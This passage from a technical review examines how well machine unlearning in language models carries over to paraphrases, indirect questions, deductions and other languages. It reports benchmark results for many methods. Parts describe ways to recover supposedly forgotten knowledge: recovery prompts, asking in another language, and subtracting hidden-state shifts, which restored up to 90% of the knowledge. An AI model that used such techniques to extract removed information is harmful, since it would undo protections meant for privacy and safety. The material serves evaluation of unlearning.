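LPF tests only rewording, because the forget set contains a question about every fact in the test. The RWKU experiment is closer to concept-level unlearning. Its model trained on paragraphs about ten people and was tested with plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, so both the wording and the format were new. JensUn lowered the worst-case score from 78.6% to 6.1% on plain questions and from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank questions. Refusal tuning lowered the same scores only to 74.8% and 89.1%.

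But JensUn also lowered accuracy on neighbouring knowledge considerably, from 60.8% to 42.4% on plain questions and from 59.6% to 40.8% on fill-in-the-blank questions, so part of the transfer may be general damage. When the method was used to remove 20 people with the same settings, the model still remembered more about them, with accuracy of 16.9% on plain questions and 20.4% on fill-in-the-blank questions. Singh and colleagues didn't test multiple-choice questions answered by letter or questions that ask for the answer to be spelled out, so it is unknown whether JensUn's forgetting carries over to answers that use different tokens.

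### Setting a minimum level of forgetting

If stopping too early leaves a model sensitive to wording, a developer could set a minimum level of forgetting and train until the model reaches it. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, do this by minimising the retain loss under a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f(\theta) \ge \alpha$$

Here $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, which rises as the model predicts the forbidden answers less well, and $\alpha$ is the required level. A multiplier $\lambda$ controls how hard each step pushes towards forgetting:

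$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - L_f)\right)$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\mu = 0.001$, a forget loss of 2 raises $\lambda$ by 0.008. If the loss then reaches 12, $\lambda$ falls by 0.002 per step and returns to zero after four steps. The method then trains only on the retain set unless the forget loss drops again. SAUL measures the forget loss after slightly shifting the weights in the direction most likely to restore the answers, so nearby versions of the model must also meet the requirement. Choi and colleagues point out that protecting against small weight changes doesn't by itself imply protection against new prompts.

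The main TOFU experiments used a threshold of 10, which is strict. If the loss is averaged over tokens, this threshold corresponds to giving each token of the answer a probability of about 0.00005.

To test new wordings, they had a GPT model paraphrase each TOFU question once, with instructions to change the sentence structure and copy no more than three words in a row. They used the paraphrases only for testing and chose all settings on the original questions. The table shows the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that Llama-3.2-1B still answered correctly:

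| Method | 2 authors, original wording | 2 authors, paraphrased | 10 authors, paraphrased | 20 authors, original wording | 20 authors, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 67.0 |
| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 | 59.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Dual AdamW | 3 or less | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SAUL | 1 or less | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

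BLUR treats forgetting and preserving usefulness as two nested optimisation problems. PDU forgets as much as it can while keeping the damage to retained knowledge within a limit. Dual AdamW, a simple baseline, keeps separate optimiser states for the forget and retain updates.

The clearest example of forgetting tied to wording is BLUR with two authors, which cut correct answers in the original wording by more than half but left performance on paraphrases as good as before unlearning. With PDU, the model still answered 8.3% of questions correctly in the original wording and 36.7% when they were paraphrased. With 20 authors, PDU's forgetting carried over almost completely to paraphrases. Training always lasted ten epochs, so unlearning 20 authors also took ten times as many updates as unlearning two. This fits the idea that longer training makes forgetting less sensitive to wording.

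SAUL's forgetting carried over well to the paraphrases, but so did that of Dual AdamW, which has no minimum level and no protection against changes to the weights. SAUL usually preserved more of the model's other knowledge, which Choi and colleagues measured by combining accuracy on the retained authors, real authors and general facts into one score. On paraphrased questions, SAUL scored 62.9 after forgetting two authors and 66.0 after forgetting 20, compared with 55.9 and 53.0 for Dual AdamW. With ten authors, both scored about 63.

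Models unlearned with SAUL and Dual AdamW also fail to answer in different ways. When Choi and colleagues asked the models to name the author born in Kuwait City on Al-Kuwaiti's date of birth, the SAUL model invented a woman called Leila Al-Sabah, while the Dual AdamW model wrote "Basma" and then repeated the word "experience". A model that produces gibberish about a target will pass any paraphrase test, because it won't answer correctly however the question is worded.

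The test has three weaknesses. The original model lost much of its accuracy on paraphrases, probably because fine-tuning had taught it each fact in one wording, so it had less to forget. Some paraphrases also give away the answer. One question asks what gender an author identifies as, and its paraphrase asks how she "classifies herself". Finally, the test uses only one paraphrase per question, so its scores don't measure the worst case across rewordings. Tan and colleagues' paraphrase test of Geometric Unlearning has the same limitation.

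### Training on the most revealing prompt

Worst-case scoring can guide training as well as testing. *MPSelectTune* (Nag, Das and colleagues, 2026) looks for the kind of prompt that reveals the most after a first round of unlearning, then trains on it again.

The concept in the main experiments is an attribute, such as gender, that a model should stop predicting. The prompt contains a short biography, and the model has to give the person's profession and gender. Two to five worked examples precede the biography. The program picks them in one of three ways: at random, half by similarity to the biography and half at random, or half from the most similar and half from the least similar. Combining the four possible example counts with the three selection methods gives 12 prompt types.

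The first stage trains on all 12. It rewards correct professions and uses a bounded loss to discourage correct genders:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = 1 - \sigma(L')$$

$L'$ is the ordinary loss on the gender label, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. On the Bios data, this lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on gender from 93.4% to an average of 61.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy ranged from 49.6% for one prompt type to 72.1% for another. The second stage trains only on the type with the highest accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy on the others. The average fell to 55.6% and the highest score to 62.7%, while accuracy on professions stayed at 99.8%.

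The main experiment tested the model on new biographies but used the same 12 prompt types as training. In another experiment, Nag and colleagues trained on half of the types and tested on the other half. After either stage of their method, the model revealed less about gender than it did after two earlier unlearning methods, which left it identifying the gender correctly 76.5% and 70.5% of the time. In both experiments, the wording of the question stays the same and the prompt types differ only in the worked examples before it, so the result shows transfer to new contexts. To cover paraphrases and other formats, a developer would have to add them to the list of prompt types.

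Nag and colleagues also train with a format loss, which penalises replies that aren't in the required form. In an ablation without this loss, the model often wrote something other than "male" or "female", which could be mistaken for forgetting. But when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, the correct gender had the higher probability 71.8% of the time.

The concept loss is itself flawed because it favours confident errors over guessing. The loss is 0.5 when the model confidently predicts the right gender, about 0.33 when its prediction is evenly split, and close to zero when it confidently predicts the wrong one. With only two possible answers, anyone could recover the right ones from a model that is always wrong by reversing its answers. The average accuracies stayed near or above 50%, so the training doesn't seem to have produced consistent errors overall, but a developer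 who pushed it further would have to watch for them.

The task also differs from the novelist's request because the model infers gender from a biography in the prompt and doesn't have to remember anything about the person. For the novelist, the developer would do the equivalent by asking many kinds of questions about him after a first round of unlearning, then training again on whichever kind the model still answers. The developer would need enough true facts about him to check those answers.

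## Indirect questions and facts that imply the target

A model can refuse every wording of a question and still reveal the answer through other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. The model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that her husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. If a developer makes it unlearn that Wyatt is Camila's child, it still names Xavier as her husband and as Wyatt's father, so anyone who combines the two answers can recover the unlearned fact.

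### Descriptions, multi-hop questions and deductions

Researchers use "indirect" for several ways of reaching a fact, which work for different reasons:

- **A description** leaves out the name. A user might ask which writer from Kuwait City has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. One of the prompts in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) similarly describes a South Asian singer of romantic Bollywood songs without naming the person.
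- **A multi-hop question** asks for something one or more steps beyond the forgotten fact, such as "What does Al-Kuwaiti's father sell?" To answer "flowers", the model normally has to use the fact that he is a florist, although neither the question nor the answer states it.
- **A deduction** combines several facts that the model gives openly, as in the family example.

A correct answer to a description or a multi-hop question usually means that the model still holds some of the knowledge it was meant to forget, unless it guessed. A model can deduce the target fact from other facts even when it has lost the target completely. Reversed questions fall in between. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is, which should also fail to say who Prince William's father is.

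Blocking deductions is a stricter goal than matching a model never trained on the concept. A model trained without any text stating that Wyatt is Camila's child would still learn who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are, so it could still deduce that Wyatt is her child. The developer has to decide whether such supporting facts belong to the concept.

### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues call forgetting "deep" if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it has forgotten, and $R$ a set of logical rules. If $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them, the model has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

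$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

In the family example, the model has to forget the target and either of the two supporting facts, so there are two minimal sets. In larger families, a fact can be inferred in many more ways. In a dataset of 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, deeply unlearning a single fact could require forgetting more than ten. For over half of the facts, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

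They unlearned 55 facts one at a time, using four methods on each of four models. GA could remove a target fact alone without much damage. They measured deep unlearning by recall, the share of a minimal set that the model had forgotten, using the minimal set with the highest share. No method reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. GA on Llama-2-7B came closest, keeping 77%.

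Even then, unlearning may not block the deduction. If recall is below 1, the model hasn't forgotten any minimal set completely, so the target still follows from the facts it retains.

Strict rules also miss facts that suggest the target without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore collected the related facts that an unlearned model still affirmed and had another language model rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly they implied the target. After unlearning, one model gave an uncertain answer about whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The rating model inferred the forgotten fact from these two.

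Wei and colleagues tested five methods on 200 real-world facts for each of two models. They scored forgetting as the relative fall in the judge's rating, once for the target alone and once with its supporting facts. In most cases, including the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20%. With NPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.244. The gap was often smaller when unlearning had damaged neighbouring knowledge. In one setting, GA's score fell only from 0.890 to 0.816, but the model also changed its answers to 27% of the questions about neighbouring facts. A small gap can therefore mean that the model has lost related knowledge along with the target.

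### How often multi-hop questions recover the answer

Earlier tests with multi-hop questions, such as those in *Breaking Chains* (2024), mostly used simple chains of facts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues added five other forms of reasoning, including elimination, aliases and properties that two things share. They built the questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. One chain question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The answer follows from the facts that he was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe, but the question never mentions France.

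They tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B: GA, NPO, RMU, task vectors, PALU and attention shifting. PALU evens out the probabilities of the model's most likely next words at the points where a sensitive answer begins. Attention shifting makes the model attend less to the important words in the forget texts.

Forgetting varied greatly with the form of reasoning. On Llama, NPO lowered accuracy by 71.9% on single-hop questions, 60.6% on chains and 31.4% on elimination questions. But in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method, accuracy fell more on chains than on single-hop questions, perhaps because a chain fails when either of its links does.

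Results are hard to interpret for questions that require reasoning backwards from a denied consequence. In one sample question, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it. The conclusion, that this person isn't his student, follows without any knowledge of the books. A model can therefore still answer such questions correctly after unlearning without drawing on any fact it was meant to forget.

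Qian and colleagues then took the questions that the models no longer answered and tried three general ways of bringing the answers back, none of which supplied new information. The table shows the percentage recovered, averaged over the three models and three recovery techniques:

| Unlearning method | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| NPO | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| Task vectors | 33.7 | 39.9 |
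| PALU | 22.4 | 32.0 |
| RMU | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| Attention shifting | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| All | 45.2 | 48.9 |

Multi-hop questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of the 54 individual comparisons and tied in two. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses direct retrieval and leaves the relations between facts intact. However, the average difference is under four points, and guessing could explain some of it, since there are few continents to choose from and one of the recovery techniques allowed five attempts per question. The high recovery rate on single-hop questions is more serious, because it means that many answers had only become harder to reach. PALU had low recovery rates, but in the Wikidata tests on Llama it also halved the model's score on a general reasoning test.

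### GONE and the facts around the target

Researchers can use knowledge graphs to automatically generate several kinds of question about the same fact. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) took facts from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense relations such as what a tool is used for. It turned each fact into direct, paraphrased and inverse questions, and into chains of two or three steps. Unlearning used only the direct questions, so the others test whether the forgetting carries over.

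Their method, NEDS, combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on up to ten neighbouring facts from the graph:

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n \left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is a question about a neighbouring fact, $y_n$ is its answer, and $w_n$ is the fact's weight. These neighbours, which the paper calls "anchors", are retain examples that mark where forgetting should stop. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, a neighbour might be his profession.

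The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B for the Wikidata questions. Forgetting is 1 minus the word overlap with the correct answer, and the last column is the overlap on unrelated facts:

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverse | Multi-hop | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
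| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

NPO's forgetting carried over almost fully to paraphrases, about half as well to multi-hop questions (after adjusting for the original scores), and hardly at all to inverse questions. On Mistral-7B, though, NPO matched NEDS on multi-hop questions and did better on inverse ones (0.730 against 0.562).

The perfect scores for NEDS should be treated with caution because other experiments in the same paper don't fit them. In a test of how well NEDS tolerates wrongly chosen neighbours, the version with correct neighbours scored only 0.062 for direct forgetting on the same model. In another test, after NEDS, the model still gave the answers to questions it was meant to forget an average probability between 0.75 and 0.79. NPO also raised the score for unrelated facts from 0.728 to 0.938. Unlearning can't have taught the model those facts, so the score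 probably reflects the form of the model's answers as well as its knowledge.

Commonsense links were harder to remove than encyclopaedic facts. GA and NPO had little effect on the ConceptNet questions, while two methods designed to edit facts did somewhat better. Dahal and colleagues suggest that commonsense knowledge is more deeply embedded in the weights. It also appears in far more training texts than facts such as who directed a film.

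Some supporting facts are more sensible to remove than others. Wei and colleagues point out that a model which has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano can work it out from the crater at its summit and the general fact that volcanic activity forms craters. The general fact would probably be harder to remove, and losing it would affect what the model knows about every other volcano. Removing the fact about Mount Fuji's crater blocks the same deduction with less effect on the model's other knowledge.

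### Forgetting a minimum cut

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DUMIC, a method that systematically chooses supporting facts and adds a few of them to the forget set. The developer can then use the expanded forget set with any unlearning method.

DUMIC first searches for paths from the subject of the target fact to its object. It prompts the model for facts about the subject, collects the people and things named in the reply, and repeats this for each of them until it reaches the object. It also decodes the model's middle layers to find names missing from the reply. On Gemma-4-31B, this increased the number of valid paths from 828 to 1,376. Another language model then rejects paths that don't support the target, and multiple-choice questions measure the original model's confidence in each remaining fact.

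The last step chooses a cut, a set of facts that includes at least one from every path. Among all possible cuts, DUMIC takes the one with the lowest total confidence:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. Confidence stands in for the cost of losing a fact, so the method tends to spare what the model knows best.

With only the three facts of the original family, the cut would be whichever supporting fact the model is less sure of. A slightly larger family shows why the method considers all the paths together. Suppose that Camila and Xavier also have a daughter, Nora, and that the model has these confidences:

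- Camila's husband is Xavier: 0.90
- Wyatt's father is Xavier: 0.60
- Nora's mother is Camila: 0.60
- Nora's father is Xavier: 0.85
- Nora's brother is Wyatt: 0.70

Camila now connects to Wyatt through Xavier, through Nora, and through both of them in either order. Four cuts break all of these paths without including an unnecessary fact:

| Facts to forget besides the target | Total confidence |
|---|---|
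| Wyatt's father, Nora's brother | 1.30 |
| Camila's husband, Nora's mother | 1.50 |
| Wyatt's father, Nora's mother, Nora's father | 2.05 |
| Camila's husband, Nora's father, Nora's brother | 2.45 |

DUMIC would choose the cut with a total of 1.30. Picking the weakest fact on each path separately could remove three facts, with a total of 1.90. After the minimum cut, the model retains the facts that Camila and Xavier are married and have a daughter, but no listed fact connects Wyatt to them. The surname he shares with Xavier is still a clue that no cut through this graph removes.

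Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter novels, choosing the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths for each model. A path scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in confidence in its weakest fact. Locality is the share of questions about nearby facts to which the model's answer stays the same. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term, with the number of forget examples for Qwen3.5-27B:

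| Forget set | Examples | Path score, Qwen | Locality, Qwen | Path score, Gemma | Locality, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets only, enlarged | 236 | 0.716 | 0.924 | – | – |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Forgetting every supporting fact broke nearly all the paths but did serious damage. With plain GA or NPO on Gemma, it reduced both locality and the reasoning score to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage.

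Unlearning the targets alone weakened many paths, with scores of about 0.8 on Qwen for GA and plain NPO. These scores may overstate how much the forgetting transferred to facts outside the forget set, because a path counts as broken when just one of its facts fails. The targets were also the best-connected facts in the novels, so some of them probably lay on each other's paths.

### Which facts to list

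The enlarged set in the table controls for the number of examples. With 236 examples in both conditions, replacing extra examples of the targets with facts from the cut raised the path score from 0.716 to 0.883 and lowered locality from 0.924 to 0.891. With the other four unlearning methods, the path score also rose and locality also fell, but the path score rose less, by 0.033 to 0.065. Having more examples accounted for about half of the total improvement over the original 100 examples for NPO with a retain term, and for three quarters of it for plain NPO. The rest came from choosing different facts.

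So which facts a developer lists can matter even when their number stays the same. Selection hardly mattered on WMDP, where the articles repeat each other. Facts about a family overlap less, and a deduction may depend on one particular fact. Selection by gradients or outliers isn't designed to find such facts, because it compares examples with each other and doesn't account for what they jointly imply.

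But the path score favours DUMIC, because it measures whether the model has lost supporting facts, and DUMIC trains the model to lose some of them. The test paths came from a separate graph built from the novels, but the two sets of facts overlap. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a person or another model could still work out the targets. The method also searches only for connected paths, so it may miss other kinds of inference, such as elimination. When the researchers doubled the number of targets to 200, the path score averaged over five unlearning methods fell from 0.915 to 0.729.

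Locality understates the loss of true and harmless facts because it leaves out all the supporting facts, including those that DUMIC deliberately removes. In the family example, the removed facts include who Wyatt's father is and who Nora's brother is, although neither Wyatt nor Nora asked the model to forget anything.

The novelist's request is simpler in one respect, because he wants the model to forget everything about him. Any path from him to another fact starts with a fact that involves him, such as who his mother is. If the model forgets all of those, it can keep the facts about everyone else. His three questions don't cover them all, so the developer should first add facts that link him to other people, including facts from texts about those people. A minimum cut based on confidence might not remove these links. If the model's confidence were higher for the fact that she is his mother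 than for the fact that she is a game developer, DUMIC would remove her profession and keep the family tie. The developer could avoid this by giving facts about other people a higher weight than facts about him.

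## Questions in other languages

A developer who wants a model to forget the novelist will probably unlearn in one language, usually English, but people will ask about him in others. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, give an example with Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning in English, their model answered an English question about his awards with an invented "Pearl of the Persia award", but in French it still gave the right answer, the Prix Goncourt.

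Forgetting could carry over to other languages because multilingual models partly share internal representations between languages. Earlier research suggests that the first layers turn a question into a representation of its meaning that is similar in every language, and that the last layers turn the answer into the words of one language. If unlearning removes a fact from the shared part, the model should lose it in every language. If it only blocks the conversion to or from English, the model can still retrieve the fact when asked in French.

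The first studies found that unlearning in one language doesn't reliably carry over to others. Choi, Min and Choo reported this in June 2024 and proposed a method for removing selected knowledge from several languages at once. Lu and Koehn, in *Learn and Unlearn*, showed that false information taught in one language spreads to others, and that unlearning in English alone doesn't remove it.

### How far forgetting spreads from English

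Three studies from 2026 taught a model new facts in every language they tested, then made it forget some of them in one language at a time. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues translated TOFU into ten languages and unlearned two authors from Aya-Expanse-8B. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) used DPO, with refusals as the preferred answers, to unlearn two authors from Qwen2.5-7B in five languages.

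Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built a benchmark called CLLPU from events after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It covers ten languages and pairs each fact to forget with a similar one to keep. For example, the model might have to forget the damage done by Hurricane Helene but remember the damage done by Hurricane Milton.

The table shows what happened in the other languages when the unlearning used only English. Scores are averages over those languages before and after unlearning. The Aya rows give the probability of the correct answer, the Qwen row a score for agreement in meaning, and the Llama rows the share of answers that another language model judged correct:

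| Model and method | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Aya, GradDiff | 0.93 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.86 |
| Aya, NPO | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
| Llama, GA, 500 facts | 0.77 → 0.00 | 0.77 → 0.00 |
| Llama, NPO, 500 facts | 0.77 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Llama, NPO, smaller set | 0.85 → 0.11 | 0.79 → 0.74 |

Forgetting spread beyond English in every case, but the amount varied widely. The last row is the best evidence that forgetting can spread almost completely while leaving similar facts mostly intact. The GA row reflects general damage to the model, which also lost the facts it should have kept.

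Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly in the language where it was applied. Their measure makes the spread look smaller than it is, because it averages over the tokens of an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens. For a 20-token answer, a score of 0.93 means that the model gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.23. A score of 0.79 means a probability of about 0.009, and a score of 0.51 means about one in a million. So even the small drop with NPO makes the full answer 26 times less likely. Such a model may still reveal the fact, though, if it puts the answer in slightly different words.

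The strength of the unlearning also differed. On Aya, the score in English itself was still 0.25 after NPO, but 0.00 after GradDiff. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues set NPO's $\beta$ to 1, a value at which its gradient fades early on long answers, while Shao and colleagues tried only 0.1 and 0.5. The weak transfer on Aya may reflect weak unlearning as much as any barrier between languages.

### Script, language family and direction

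English is not equally close to every language. The next table comes from Xiang and colleagues' experiment on the Qwen model that had learned the facts in all five languages. It shows how many points the score on the forgotten authors fell, from starting values between 92 and 100:

| Unlearned in | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 45 | 49 | 19 | 8 |
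| German | 39 | 84 | 28 | 21 | 8 |
| Turkish | 32 | 30 | 87 | 11 | 5 |
| Russian | 13 | 13 | 11 | 85 | 7 |
| Chinese | 11 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 90 |

Forgetting spread most among English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, although Turkish is unrelated to the other two. Russian belongs to the same family as English and German but uses another alphabet, and forgetting spread much less between it and them. Script therefore seems to matter more than family, although family may explain why forgetting spread more from English to Russian than to Chinese.

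One possible reason is that the novelist's name looks much the same in English, German and Turkish but consists of entirely different tokens in Russian and Chinese. None of these studies separated the effect of a shared name from that of a shared alphabet.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish. They also wrote the Chinese and Hindi versions in Latin letters, which changed the script but not the language. They unlearned 20 authors and counted a value above 0.1 on TOFU's statistical test as a pass.

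When the researchers used their own method to unlearn the authors from Llama 3 in English, the forgetting carried over to Hindi in Latin letters (0.174) but not to Hindi in its usual script (0.040). Unlearning in Hindi carried over to English when the Hindi was in Latin letters (0.112) but not when it was in the usual script (0.002). The multilingual model Aya-23 gave similar results. On Llama 4, though, forgetting that started in English carried over only slightly better to Hindi in Latin letters than to Hindi in its usual script (0.095 against 0.085).

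Poor translation is an unlikely explanation. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) reported that bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of a sample of the ordinary Hindi translations and 94.25% of the romanised ones. The paper's other evidence comes from the January experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Script can't explain all of the transfer either, because unlearning in Japanese with GradDiff lowered Aya's score in Korean from 0.93 to 0.29, although the two languages use different scripts. Their grammar is similar, and Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that similarity of sentence structure predicted transfer better than similarity of sounds did, though they did not include script in the comparison. The correlation between sentence structure and transfer was at most 0.40, so sentence structure accounts for no more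 than 16% of the variation between pairs of languages.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning carries over to other languages better when it is done in a language with more pretraining data. The English results fit this, but Qwen was trained on a great deal of Chinese, and unlearning in Chinese had little effect on the other four languages. On Aya, GradDiff in Indonesian lowered the English score from 0.98 to 0.34, almost as far as GradDiff in French did (0.32), although Indonesian has far fewer resources.

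Transfer in one direction is also a weak predictor of transfer in the other. With GradDiff on Llama, Shao and colleagues found that unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 on English questions about the targets, while unlearning in English left only 0.009 on Bengali ones. But unlearning in English doesn't always transfer better. With a variant of GradDiff that also keeps predictions on retained data close to the original model's, unlearning in English left 38% of Aya's original score in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 20% in English.

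Some of this asymmetry depends on the language in which the model learned the facts. Xiang and colleagues also trained Qwen in one language at a time. When it had learned the facts only in Turkish, unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. When it had learned them only in English, unlearning them in Turkish lowered its English score by 16 points. When it had learned them in all five languages, these drops were 49 and 32 points, so the gap was less than half as large.

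Individual answers can be misleading about which way forgetting spreads more easily between languages. In the Prix Goncourt example, unlearning in French removed the answer in both languages, while unlearning in English did not. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues present this as a sign that forgetting spreads more easily from French to English than the reverse. Their average scores don't support that, since GradDiff in English lowered the French score to 0.24 and GradDiff in French lowered the English score to 0.32. The model unlearned in French also answered the French question by repeating "Kaité Mahfouz", which suggests that unlearning damaged the model.

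### Shared knowledge and language-specific routes

A model can store a fact but be unable to express it in the language of the question. When Qwen had learned about the authors only in English, it scored 11 on German questions. Telling it to answer them in English raised the score by 61 points. The model had evidently processed the question and retrieved the fact, but couldn't put the answer into German.

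This helps explain why unlearning in English removed more than half of the Turkish knowledge from the Qwen model that had learned the facts only in Turkish, even though that model scored just 11 on English questions. The English questions probably reached the same internal representation as the Turkish ones, so suppressing answers to the English questions also affected Turkish. Across the 20 language pairs, unlearning transferred more where switching the language of the answer had helped more (correlation 0.50).

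Asking for an answer in another language does not generally recover forgotten facts, however. Shao and colleagues tried it on Llama models that had learned each fact in all ten languages before unlearning. The average score on forgotten facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024, and the score on retained facts also fell. When a model can already express a fact in the language of the question, answering in another language only makes the task harder.

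Xiang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after unlearning to see where it acts. For most languages, the states stayed almost the same in the early and middle layers and changed greatly in the late layers. For Chinese questions, they changed in somewhat earlier layers. This suggests that DPO left most of the shared knowledge in place and interfered with how the model turns it into an answer.

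Xiang and colleagues then tried to reverse the change while the model was running. They made a copy of the model forget a different group of authors, measured how this shifted its hidden states on English questions, and subtracted that shift from the hidden states of the original unlearned model. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B, without using any of the forgotten answers. It also recovered some answers in the other languages, though the shift was measured only on English questions. These figures are close to a best case for an attacker, because they chose how strongly to apply the correction by testing it on the forgotten questions.

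Lizzo and Heck's method, UNLEARN, edits the weights directly. It freezes all but one layer at a time, trains a small change to that layer on the facts to forget, and finds the directions in which the weights moved. It then compares these directions with those for unrelated tasks and removes the ones that belong to the facts to forget.

Doing this separately for each language shows which directions the languages share. Suppose that learning a fact in English shifts three weights by (3, 1, 0) and learning it in Spanish shifts them by (3, 0, 1). Both changes are large in the first weight, so (1, 0, 0) is the shared direction. The remainder is (0, 1, 0) for English and (0, 0, 1) for Spanish. Removing the shared direction takes away most of both changes, while removing (0, 1, 0) affects only the English change.

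When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared directions from a real model, the model passed the forgetting test in every language. When they removed the remainder for one language, it passed mainly in that language. They conclude that a shared core carries most of each fact. But if removing either part is enough to make the model forget in a given language, the model may need both parts to answer, and the experiment doesn't show which part holds more of the fact.

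### When apparent transfer is damage

Lizzo and Heck also tested six loss-based methods, including GA, NPO and GradDiff. None passed the forgetting test in a language other than the one used for unlearning, but UNLEARN passed for several language pairs. On Llama 3, for example, it scored 0.197 from English to Spanish and 0.182 from Spanish to English.

These failures don't necessarily mean the models still knew the facts. After unlearning in English with GradDiff, Llama 3 kept almost all its usefulness in English (0.587, down from 0.623) but almost none in Spanish (0.048, down from 0.592). A model that can barely answer in Spanish doesn't resemble one that never learned about the authors, so it fails the test. If the test counted correct answers instead, the same model would appear to have forgotten almost perfectly.

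The same caution applies to UNLEARN's failure on ordinary Hindi, because the model's usefulness in Hindi had fallen from 0.410 to 0.284. In October, Lizzo and Heck presented such failures as evidence that people can still get the information by asking in another language. The test alone can't show that, although the Prix Goncourt answer is a direct example of it.

The comparison may also be unfair to NPO, which failed even in English (0.029) and reduced the model's usefulness there from 0.623 to 0.230. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, NPO with a retain loss passed with the same number of authors, though on another model and under a slightly easier threshold.

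Shao and colleagues measured this kind of damage more directly, because each target fact in their benchmark has a neighbour that the model should keep. They unlearned 500 facts in each of the ten languages separately and averaged the results. The scores are overlaps with the correct answer, on questions in the language used for unlearning ("same") and in the other nine:

| | To forget, same | To forget, others | To keep, same | To keep, others |
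|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Retrained without the targets | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| GA | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| GradDiff | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

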